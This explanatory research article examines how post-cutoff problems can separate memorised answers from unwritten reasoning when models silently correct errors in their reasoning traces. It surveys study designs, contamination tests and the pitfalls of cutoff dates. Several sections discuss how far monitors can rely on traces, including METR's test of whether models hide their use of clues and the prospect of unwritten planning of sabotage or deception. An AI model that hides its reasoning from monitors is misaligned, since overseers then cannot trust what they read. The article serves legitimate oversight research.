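# Post-cutoff problems as a control in studies of how AI models reason

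## Why remembering an answer can look like silent error correction

A post-cutoff problem is a task, such as an exam question or contest problem, that first became public after a language model's training data ends. Researchers commonly use these problems to get test scores that memorisation cannot inflate, but they can also serve as a control in studies of how models reason. A model sometimes makes a mistake in its written working and still reaches the right answer. It may have done correct work that it didn't write down, or it may have already memorised the answer. Repeating the study on problems too new to have been memorised helps distinguish between these explanations.

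### Reasoning traces and training data

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a maths problem, most current models write out intermediate steps before they state an answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or in many papers the chain of thought. A single sampled response to a problem is called a rollout. The network can carry out only a short chain of dependent operations while producing each token, so for a longer calculation the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps.

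Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers then usually fine-tune it on smaller sets of example questions and answers and, if it is meant to reason, train it further with reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a common form of reinforcement learning for mathematics, in which the model attempts a problem and a rule assigns a reward of 1 if the final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the steps, so a flawed derivation that ends in the correct answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

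Exam problems can enter the training data at any of these stages. Researchers call it contamination when the data contains test problems, their solutions or close copies. Wu and colleagues point to GitHub, a site where programmers share files, including copies of well-known test sets with the official solutions. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, add online discussions that rephrase a test question, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another model's output. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) warns that developers could add test problems in the final training stage and leave little detectable evidence.

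Wu and colleagues tested how much models retain by giving them the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition-style problems, and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from Alibaba, reproduced the missing 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, the Qwen model's completion rate fell to zero and its answer rate to 2%. It also completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, and none of the 30 from 2025. Given 80% of the text, it completed 5 of the 30 problems from 2025, so guessing can explain a few completions when most of a problem is visible, but not half of MATH-500.

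*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separately discusses a weaker form of exposure called task contamination, in which the model has seen many problems of the same type but not the test problem itself. A model that has seen 10,000 school word problems may solve the next one by doing little more than filling in a familiar pattern. A new exam guards against the model remembering the exam's own questions, but does much less to rule out the effect of practice on similar ones.

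### Faithfulness and silent correction

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it doesn't list every internal operation. Nobody can yet observe the whole internal process, so researchers mostly look for traces that cannot fully explain the answer. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that many tests therefore measure only whether the answer depends on anything besides the written text, which is narrower than faithfulness.

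A silent correction is an error in one step of a trace that a later step or the answer puts right without acknowledging it. Take an invented problem: a hall has 14 rows of 23 seats, and buyers have taken 57 of them. How many are left? Suppose a model writes:

1. The hall has 14 × 23 = 312 seats.
2. Buyers have taken 57.
3. That leaves 265 seats.

The answer is right, but it does not follow from the written steps. The product is 322, and continuing from the 312 in the trace would give 255. No line mentions the error. If the model had added "wait, that should be 322", the trace would contain the correction and account for the right answer. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction between stated and unstated corrections in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, which studied how models recover from errors that the researchers had inserted.

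Papers also call this pattern a restoration error. The term comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023), which tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a small optimisation task. The paper drew each solution as a graph in which every intermediate result is a node and the results it depends on are its parents. A node has a local error if its parents are right but the operation on them is wrong, and a propagation error if the operation is right but a parent was already wrong. It has a restoration error if its value is right although the computation behind it is wrong. In the hall example, 312 is a local error and 265 is a restoration error. Later work added the requirement that the correction be silent, meaning that the model does not acknowledge it.

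Dziri and colleagues already took restoration errors as a sign of memorisation. These errors were common in the puzzles and the optimisation task. In multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in their computation graph. The inference is plausible but loose, because the optimisation task ends in a yes-or-no choice for each number in a list, and a faulty computation has a fair chance of producing the right value by luck. Lucky answers are a problem in all studies of this kind, and questions with many possible answers make them less likely.

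### Recall, unwritten computation and mislabelling

With luck set aside, the hall trace still has three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the model recalled the answer, 265, from its training data, so the wrong 312 didn't affect it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They define "Miracle Steps" as abrupt jumps to a correct result with no valid derivation before them. They made a small model answer without any written steps and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems where solutions were flawed in other ways but still reached the correct answer. After considering easy problems, guessable answers and rough approximation as alternatives, they concluded that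 memorisation was probably a significant contributor. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but 63% is also high, and a model that could do part of the calculation internally would also rank the correct answer higher.

The rival account is unwritten computation, in which the network worked out 322 correctly and used it in the subtraction without writing it down. Models do some arithmetic this way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that a mid-sized reasoning model could answer roughly one in five school maths problems in English, French or Chinese before writing any steps. It could rarely do this on AIME problems. The school problems come from a public test set, so the model may have remembered some of the answers. Liu and colleagues found partial memorisation but judged that internal reasoning was still evident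 in the languages with the most training data. Lan and colleagues' method has the same ambiguity, since a correct answer without steps can come from memory or from internal calculation.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) provides cleaner evidence because its experiments used models with controlled training data. On the hardest problems, which were more difficult than those seen in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. Recall of a stored answer is a poor explanation for these cases. The paper notes, however, that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning, and that the experiments did not measure whether any took place.

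The remaining possibility is that nothing needed correcting and the labeller made a mistake. This is unlikely in the hall trace, but real traces are messier. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that computes x = −5 where the right value is 5, for a question that asks only for the absolute value of x. The step is wrong, but the written working still leads to the correct answer without any hidden correction. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped how steps feed into one another in several models' traces and found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and only 6.0% fed into a correct one. A labeller who counted every wrong step in a successful trace would mostly be counting abandoned attempts. Labelling is also hard to automate. Yee and colleagues could not build an accurate labeller from a language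 model, so they annotated their traces by hand. Many later studies rely on a language model labeller, known as an autorater.

All three explanations can fit a single trace. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give an example in which a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o calls the number in the basket y, writes y = 2 × y, and two steps later uses y = 2 × 70 = 140. The problem comes from a public data set, so the model may have seen it in training. The model could also have doubled 70 without writing out the steps. Or "2 × y" may be a typing slip, since the sentence before it states the relation correctly. Arcuschin and colleagues counted the trace as a silent correction and suspected that contamination explained the cases they found.

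Published papers do not always distinguish between these explanations. Barez and colleagues attribute silent corrections to "unverbalised computations" and, in the next sentence, to memorised knowledge. The 2025 version of their paper said "pattern recognition" instead of memorised knowledge. *GRACE* (2026), which provides step-by-step labels for reasoning over supplied documents, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In one of its two worked examples, the model relied on memorised knowledge, and in the other it partly detected its mistake and adjusted.

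### What is at stake for people who read traces

Oversight of AI systems increasingly relies on the reasoning trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes how people, and other models acting as monitors, read the trace to judge whether a system reasoned safely, honestly or competently. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought make a central claim that depends on the trace reflecting the model's real computation, as do 14 of 35 papers in medical AI. These figures are rough because an autorater classified the papers from excerpts, but the reliance is clearly common.

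The best argument for this reliance is that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) gave models maths questions they could not solve, along with clues to the answers, and varied how hard the clues were to decipher. Where deciphering a clue required written steps, METR found only three rollouts out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of the clue. METR argues that planning sabotage is probably complex enough to require written reasoning too.

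If a model made a silent correction using computation it didn't write down, that would be a counterexample to that argument, and its seriousness would depend on how much work was missing. A single unwritten multiplication isn't very worrying. nostalgebraist makes the related point that on an easy question, the trace and the answer may both report something the network had computed before writing anything, which isn't sinister. But if a model silently repaired the decisive step of a hard contest problem, there would be reason to worry that other kinds of decisive steps could also be missing from the traces that monitors read.

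Recall is a narrower concern than hidden reasoning. It misleads anyone who assumes the answer came from the trace, but it can happen only when the model has seen the solution before, and it may be limited to famous problems whose solutions are widely available online. A novel plan to deceive an overseer has no published solution to recall. A monitor who mistook recall for hidden reasoning would therefore distrust traces in situations like this, where they may still be informative.

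### Controlling a score and controlling a process

A model cannot have memorised a problem that nobody had published when its developers gathered the training data. The model's training cutoff is the date after which that data is supposed to contain nothing. As a control, researchers collect problems from after the cutoff, run the same model on them with the same instructions, and label the traces in the same way. If silent corrections still appear, recall of those particular problems is not producing them. If they disappear while the model still solves comparable problems, recall is the likely cause of the corrections seen on the older problems.

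In its familiar use the same device gives an honest score. There the quantity of interest is the share of problems the model gets right, and a fall from old problems to new ones suggests that contamination had inflated the old figure. In a study of reasoning, the quantity of interest is the rate of a behaviour inside the trace:

silent-correction rate = correct rollouts that contain a silent correction ÷ all correct rollouts

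A model's score and its rate of silent correction can change independently. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 old problems and 50 of 100 new ones, with one rollout for each. If 8 of the 80 correct rollouts and 5 of the 50 contain a silent correction, the rate is 10% in both groups, and recall is probably not the main cause of the corrections, even though the old score may be badly inflated. If the counts are 8 and 0, recall looks much more likely, even if the model had scored the same on both sets.

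Measuring a model's reasoning process also requires a judgement about every step, whereas scoring its answers requires only an answer key. Using new problems does not make those judgements more accurate. A labeller who mistakes harmless slips for errors will do so on this year's exam too. If the rate of apparent silent error correction persists on new problems, the cause could therefore be unwritten computation or mislabelling, and only a closer reading of the traces can distinguish them. An autorater adds another problem because it is a language model with its own training data. It may have memorised the solutions to the old problems but not the new ones, and may then spot errors more reliably in one group than in the other.

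## Choosing a comparison that can separate recall from reasoning

The easiest way to test whether recall causes silent corrections is to repeat the study on a new exam and see whether the corrections still appear. The most informative way is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they saw the test problems. Two other designs fall between these in strength and in the resources they require. The stronger designs rule out more rival explanations but need more models, problems or computing power.

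### New problems alone

In the simplest design, researchers count silent corrections on new problems only, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the 2024 Putnam exam, a university maths contest. A few carefully checked cases are enough to show that the model can make silent corrections on problems it has never seen, provided that the problems really were new and the training data contained no near-duplicate (an older problem so similar that its solution gives away the new answer).

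The design can't show how much recall contributed to the original finding. For that, researchers also need the rate on old problems.

### Old and new problems in one model

Running the same model on both old and new problems supplies the missing rate. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used this design to study scores. It treated the training cutoff as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that happens to sort cases into groups. The paper compared how GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 each scored on sets of coding and problem-solving problems released before and after the model's cutoff. Because the same model attempts all the problems, differences in ability or writing style between models can't affect the result.

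Differences between the problems can still confound a comparison of results from before and after a model's cutoff. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after its reported cutoff. The model had a hit among its top five forecasts 74.4% of the time for the earlier periods and 72.8% for the later ones, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). That looks like weak evidence against a large memory effect, but the two groups also differed in how many papers they covered and perhaps in how hard the topics were. The paper therefore does not treat the interval as a limit on the effect of contamination.

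Silent corrections may be especially sensitive to differences in difficulty. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces on problems needing 23 operations, compared with 7.5% at 20 operations and 0.5% at 15. None of the problems had a published solution to recall. A researcher who labelled the harder problems "old" and the easier ones "new" would find a large gap and might attribute it to memory. Matching problems for difficulty reduces this risk, but only for the kinds of difficulty that researchers can measure.

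### Two models with different cutoffs

A second model that saw neither exam can show how much the exams differ for reasons other than recall. Suppose model A's training data ends before both exams, and model B's ends between them. If the first exam simply invites more silent corrections, model A should make more of them there too. Subtracting A's gap between the exams from B's leaves the part that goes with exposure. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

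effect of exposure = (B's rate on the first exam − B's rate on the second) − (A's rate on the first exam − A's rate on the second)

Here is an invented example, with rates of silent correction among correct traces:

| | First exam | Second exam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (saw neither exam) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Model B (saw the first exam only) | 3.5% | 1.4% | 2.1 points |

The estimated effect of exposure is (3.5 − 1.4) − (2.0 − 1.5) = 1.6 percentage points. B made silent corrections in 3.5% of its correct traces on the first exam, but the rate would be expected to be about 1.9% if B had not seen that exam.

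*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used the same method to measure how training on a batch of text changes a model's performance on that text, and it states two assumptions. One is parallel trends, which here means that if neither model had seen the exams, both models' rates would have changed by the same amount from the first exam to the second. The second exam can be harder, as long as the extra difficulty affects both rates equally. The other assumption is that exposure has no effect before it happens, which here means that the first exam had not leaked into A's training data, nor the second into B's.

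Parallel trends is the harder assumption to defend. Model B is newer and probably better at maths, and if its improvement is mostly in algebra, an exam with more algebra will widen its gap without any recall. The result also depends on whether researchers compare rates by subtraction or by ratio. Suppose model A had shown rates of 8% and 6% instead of 2% and 1.5%. The ratio between its rates would be the same, so comparing by ratio would still put B's excess at about 1.6 points, but subtraction would put it at only 0.1. Researchers should therefore choose between the two methods before they see the results, and pick two models whose rates on the second exam are similar.

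The silent correction rate is also complicated by covering only correct rollouts. On the first exam, recall may let model B solve problems it would otherwise have failed, which adds new traces to the count. Reporting silent corrections as a share of both correct rollouts and all attempts would show how much this matters.

Adding more models doesn't help if the exposed ones are also the most capable. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) grouped models by whether they came out before or after each test set. In a collection of 12 models and 11 test sets, nine of the sets had no model old enough to be unexposed. A larger collection of 69 models had a few unexposed ones, but they were so weak that the estimated effect of exposure on one set switched between positive and negative depending on the averaging method. Xiao and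 Cheng got a stable estimate only by choosing a test set from the middle of the models' date range, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

The ideal pair of models would share a design and training recipe and differ only in when their data ends. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used such models in *Reading or Remembering?* to study memory of economic outcomes. They gave each model a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so blind guessing should score 0.5. Yet a model whose data ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about. General expectations about dates and eras were enough to beat chance. Similarly, models probably make some silent corrections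 without recall, and testing an unexposed model is the best way to measure how often.

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared neighbouring models in the series on questions from the quarters between their cutoffs. Both models in each pair answered the same questions, but there were only 16 to 20 per comparison. The intervals were 0.61 to 1.08 wide on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, so the researchers could not tell whether these small models remembered anything.

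### Copies trained with and without the test problems

The strongest design controls which test problems a model sees in training. Researchers can split a problem set at random, add one half to the training data and hold back the other. Alternatively, they can train two copies of a model on data that is identical except that only one copy's data includes the test problems. In both cases, researchers know which problems each model saw, and the unseen problems are not systematically harder or easier than the seen ones.

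Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. With up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models trained with none. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the models had memorised particular texts rather than become better at maths.

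The gains also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little or no exposure. A study of silent corrections should therefore use the same temperature throughout, because changing it could make recall appear or disappear. Long solutions were also harder to reproduce than short ones.

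Training from scratch is expensive, and the largest model in that study had only 344 million parameters. To reduce the cost, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added different questions to a single training run, repeating some 4 times and others 12, 36 or 144 times, and held back 10,000 for comparison. After a long stretch of further training, the effect was still detectable for questions repeated 144 times and 4 times, but not 12 or 36, which is hard to explain as a memory effect. The paper suggests that the groups of questions may have differed in some systematic way, a reminder that even a deliberate experiment needs comparable groups.

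Adding the problems late in training takes even less compute. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture in which 10% of the examples were contest problems from AIME and a similar set. However, late exposure may not have the same effect as early exposure. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models, including an 8-billion-parameter version that its developers deliberately trained on test questions in the final stage. That version's scores rose less than the developers expected and never became perfect.

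These experiments measured scores or tested ways to detect exposure. To study silent corrections, researchers would also have to label the steps in both copies' traces and choose carefully what to insert into the training data. A model that has memorised a complete solution may write it out, leaving no errors to correct. Recall should produce silent corrections mainly when the model remembers the answer better than the steps. Researchers could therefore train one copy on full solutions, another on problems with only their final answers, and a third on neither.

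### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what researchers should expect if only one explanation applies, assuming that old and new problems are similarly hard, the model solves enough of both, and the same person or autorater labels every trace.

| Comparison | Recall | Unwritten computation | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems alone | Silent corrections vanish | They persist | They persist |
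| Old and new problems, one model | Higher rate on old problems | Similar rates | Similar rates, unless the autorater knows the old solutions |
| Two models, difference-in-differences | Effect above zero | About zero | About zero |
| Copies with and without the problems | Higher rate in the exposed copy | Same rate | Same rate |
| Old problems with changed numbers | Rate falls | Rate stays similar | Rate stays similar |
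| Careful rereading by people | Cases hold up | Cases hold up | Cases disappear |

The mislabelling column shows another advantage of using two models. An autorater that can recall the solutions to the first exam will label both models' traces with the same bias, so most of the bias should cancel in the subtraction. It won't cancel if each model labels its own traces.

Real cases may have mixed causes, so a fall from 4% to 2% could mean that recall produced half of the old cases and something else produced the rest.

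Silent corrections that persist on new problems are easier to interpret than ones that vanish. Their persistence shows that recall isn't necessary to produce them, even if the new exam is harder or covers different topics. Recall may still have produced some of the cases on the old exam.

If silent corrections vanish on the new exam, recall is only one possible explanation. A model that can silently repair a slip in a two-digit multiplication may be unable to repair one in a harder calculation, so its errors lead to wrong answers and are no longer counted. The new exam might ask for proofs, where a grader who reads the steps would reject an uncorrected error. The autorater might miss mistakes in unfamiliar problems, or the sample might be too small to show a rare behaviour. Recall becomes the better explanation if a comparable model that saw neither exam shows no such drop.

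### Cutting the trace short

Other tests check for recall directly on the old problems. They don't require knowing a model's cutoff, so researchers can run them alongside any of the designs above.

One approach is to remove some or all of the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each trace after every sentence and asked for an answer at that point. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. They also replaced traces with strings of dots to see whether the model could use the extra tokens for unwritten reasoning. Accuracy did not improve, which is evidence against that possibility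 in this early model.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined the internal activity of five small models just before they began to write. On most of the yes-or-no tasks, a simple statistical test on that activity predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC was lower on logic puzzles (0.69 to 0.88), where written steps generally helped the models more. But an early answer isn't necessarily recalled. A model that knows who Lionel Messi is can judge a sentence about him that it has never seen.

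If a model still answers correctly without its reasoning trace, it may have recalled the answer or calculated it internally. The Zero-CoT Probe from Lan and colleagues separates the two by comparing the model's performance on the original problems and on altered copies, which have new wording and new numbers of similar size but need the same steps. In both cases, the probe makes the model answer immediately, for instance by starting its response with "The final answer is". A model that calculates internally should do about equally well on both versions, whereas recall should help only with the originals.

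One experiment tested two maths models on problems from the MATH training set, which both models' developers say they used, and on altered copies of those problems. Without written steps, Qwen2.5-Math answered 49.3% of the originals and 31.3% of the altered copies, while DeepSeek-Math answered 37.3% and 20.4%. The gaps nearly disappeared on GSM1K, a set of school problems published after both models' cutoffs. Qwen2.5-Math answered 23.3% of those originals and 22.2% of the altered copies, and DeepSeek-Math answered 16.0% and 18.3%.

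The gaps on MATH are good evidence of recall. Recall can't explain Qwen's 31.3% on problems that Lan and colleagues had just made. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, but the figure suggests that Qwen both recalls answers and does a fair amount of arithmetic without writing it down.

The probe measures recall across a whole problem set, so it can't show whether the model recalled the answer in a particular trace. It would also miss recall that happens only after the model has written a few steps. With closed models, researchers can't write the start of the response themselves, so they have to ask for an immediate answer, which future models may be less likely to give.

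A more general limit is that a model can need its trace even when the trace is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports results for models trained on solutions in which a program had scrambled the first 30% of sentences. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for models trained to answer without a trace. A truncation test would correctly show that their traces mattered, even though the traces were invalid.

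### Completing a problem from its opening words

A model that can finish a problem's text from its opening words has probably seen that text. Wu and colleagues used this test on MATH-500. In a version by Lan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math received only the first 40% of each problem and had 16 attempts. It reached the right answer for 38.6% of the MATH problems but only 19.1% of paraphrased ones. The test relies on exact wording, so it can easily miss a model that learned a problem from a forum post or another model's paraphrase.

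A more elaborate version helped to discredit one of the best-known coding tests, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source software, each with a human-written fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes giving GPT-5 each task and its official fix, then allowing it 15 turns to draw task-specific details out of another model. A separate model rated how much the questioned model revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had given away too much. Staff then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

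All three models tested reproduced the official fix or details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix after seeing a short snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

OpenAI first became suspicious after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2's trace mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. A study that looks only for missing steps would overlook cases like this, where the recall is visible in the trace.

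A model that reproduces a text has seen it, but may not have used that memory in a particular rollout. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model hasn't seen the text, because a different prompt might have worked. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of exposure there. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so low exposure doesn't guarantee a sound test.

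### Changing the numbers or the rules

Altered copies can also reveal recall when the model writes out its steps as usual. In the hall problem from the previous section, changing 23 seats per row to 24 changes the right answer from 265 to 279. If the model still answers 265, it has probably remembered the original problem, where the recalled answer would have looked like a success.

Rewording a problem without changing its answer is a weaker test, and it requires comparison with a clean model, one that has not seen the test questions. Xiao and Cheng measured how much accuracy models lost when the wording changed, then subtracted the clean model's loss. They checked this method on fine-tuned models whose exposure to the test questions was known. Models trained on leaked test questions lost an average of 18.7 points more than the clean model, while those trained on legitimate practice questions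 lost 1.2 points less. The subtraction mattered because rewording made one test set harder for every model, and even clean models lost about 21 points on it. The method failed to detect models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, and detecting them required newly written questions.

Some researchers change the rules of arithmetic instead. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) kept the word problems from GSM8K, a popular school maths set, but gave the four arithmetic operators new meanings, which they stated in the prompt. The steps kept their structure, but the published answers were now wrong. By one statistical measure, the share of problems that the model Qwen3-4B appeared to have memorised fell from 28.2% to zero.

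New rules don't always change the answer. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) used nine kinds of altered arithmetic and found that ordinary arithmetic still gave the right answer to about 20% of the questions. Swapping addition and multiplication, for example, leaves 2 + 2 = 4. Researchers testing for recall should exclude such questions.

Unfamiliar rules also make a problem harder. When models had to work out the rules from examples, they often fell back on ordinary arithmetic, and a specialised maths model scored lower than a general one of the same size (25.3% against 29.1% with eight examples). A wrong answer may therefore come from habit rather than memory of the particular problem. Changing only the numbers avoids this. But like a new exam, it does little to control for practice on similar problems, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* calls task contamination.

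### Planting errors

The tests so far depend on the model making a mistake on its own. Yee and colleagues instead inserted mistakes into correct traces for school maths problems. They changed a number, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

The study used three types of error, which the hall problem can illustrate:

- A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, such as writing 24 seats per row when the question gives 23.
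- A calculation error changes a new result where it first appears, such as writing 312 for 14 × 23.
- A propagated calculation error changes that result and also a later use of it, so that 312 appears twice.

The error types differ in how much the text helps the model find the right number. After a copying error, the model can find it by looking back at the question. After a calculation error, it has to redo the multiplication or remember the result. A propagated error makes the wrong number look more credible because the text repeats it.

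GPT-4, the only model in this part of the study, recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones. Recoveries that acknowledged the error followed the same pattern, while silent recoveries depended much less on the type of error. Yee and colleagues concluded that different mechanisms probably produce the two kinds of recovery. If silent recoveries came mainly from looking back at the question, they should have become much rarer when the question no longer contained the right number. Recall and unwritten computation are both better explanations of the result.

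The experiment could not distinguish between those two explanations, because all the problems came from public sets that GPT-4 may have seen. A planted error also differs from a natural one, since the model may have had no trouble with that step. Researchers could address the first weakness by planting the same types of error in problems from before and after the model's training cutoff. If silent recovery from calculation errors were equally common in both groups, recall would be an unlikely cause. Mislabelling would also be less of a worry, because the researchers would know where each error was and could check in advance that it affected the answer.

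## Establishing that a problem is newer than the training data

Comparing old and new problems only works if researchers know which problems the model could have seen. The year of an exam isn't enough to establish this, because the exam could have been published at any stage of the model's development. A developer collects text up to some date, trains a model on it for months, adds further training on other material, releases the model, and may later replace it with an updated version under the same name. The safest approach is to use only problems published after the release of the exact version being tested, although this excludes many problems that the model probably never saw.

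### The dates developers publish

Anthropic distinguishes two cutoffs for its Claude models. The training data cutoff is the end of the period the data covers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026, and Anthropic released the model on September 1.

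The two cutoffs can also be months apart. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable through January 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months it covers.

The end of a model's training data is easy to confuse with the end of its reliable knowledge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, while Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.1 gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge, under the heading "Knowledge cutoff". A researcher who saw only the February date might treat a contest from March 2025 as new, even though the training data could include the contest and four months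 of online discussion about it.

OpenAI publishes a single knowledge cutoff date for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026, and its *Compare models* gives May 18 and June 1, 2026 for two other recent models. These dates are precise to the day, but "knowledge cutoff" could mean either the date of the last text collected or the end of the period that the training data covers well.

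Some documentation omits dates that readers would expect. Anthropic's *Models overview* refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for both cutoffs, but the Hub describes the kinds of training data behind Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 without giving dates (Anthropic, 2026). Developers also revise these pages, so researchers should save a copy of any they rely on.

### Later training and silent updates

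A stated cutoff may not cover every stage of training. Anthropic describes pretraining followed by "substantial post-training", on data that can include synthetic text from other models, users' bug reports and feedback, and material that users have allowed the company to train on. A new contest problem could enter by any of these routes; a user might, for example, paste it into a conversation and report that the model got it wrong. None of the model pages above gives a separate end date for post-training data. Contest problems are especially likely to enter during post-training, because reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check.

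A hosted model can also change after its release. Researchers usually reach commercial models through an API, which lets their programs send prompts to a model on the developer's computers. The model name in each request may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Or it may be an alias, which the developer can redirect to a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says that the snapshot behind the alias chat-latest "will be regularly updated". OpenAI's *Changelog* lists one such update on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI announced another on October 7. Two papers that name chat-latest may therefore report results from different models.

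An ordinary model name is not always safer, because a company can update the model and keep the name. OpenAI did this on February 10, 2026, when it updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to improve its style. Such an update may not train the model on any new exam problems, but outsiders can't check. The announcements can also be very brief. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the release notes for OpenAI's March 2025 update to chatgpt-4o-latest were a single tweet.

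In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic makes the firmer promise that it never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. This includes the undated IDs it has used since the Claude 4.6 generation. Some earlier models also have aliases, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", which refers to the most recent dated snapshot of that model.

The software around a fixed model, including the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, can still change. These changes can't give a model the answers to an exam, but they could affect how often it makes silent corrections. Researchers should therefore run the old and new problems during the same period and in mixed order, instead of reusing last year's rollouts for the old set.

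### Estimating a cutoff from outside

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff by testing what a model knows. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, did this by measuring how well models predicted different versions of the same text. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10 on that text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, often because its training data contained something very similar.

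Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They averaged each model's perplexity by month, after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5% of measurements. They called the month with the lowest average the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

Three families of models trained on the Pile, an open data set containing a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as expected. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but they predicted versions from 2019 best.

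Cheng and colleagues searched open training data and found two causes for mismatches between a model's stated and effective cutoffs. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and deduplication programs often miss slightly different versions of the same article. Falcon-RW had an effective cutoff of around January 2020 for Wikipedia articles, even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia itself, because other websites had copied the articles.

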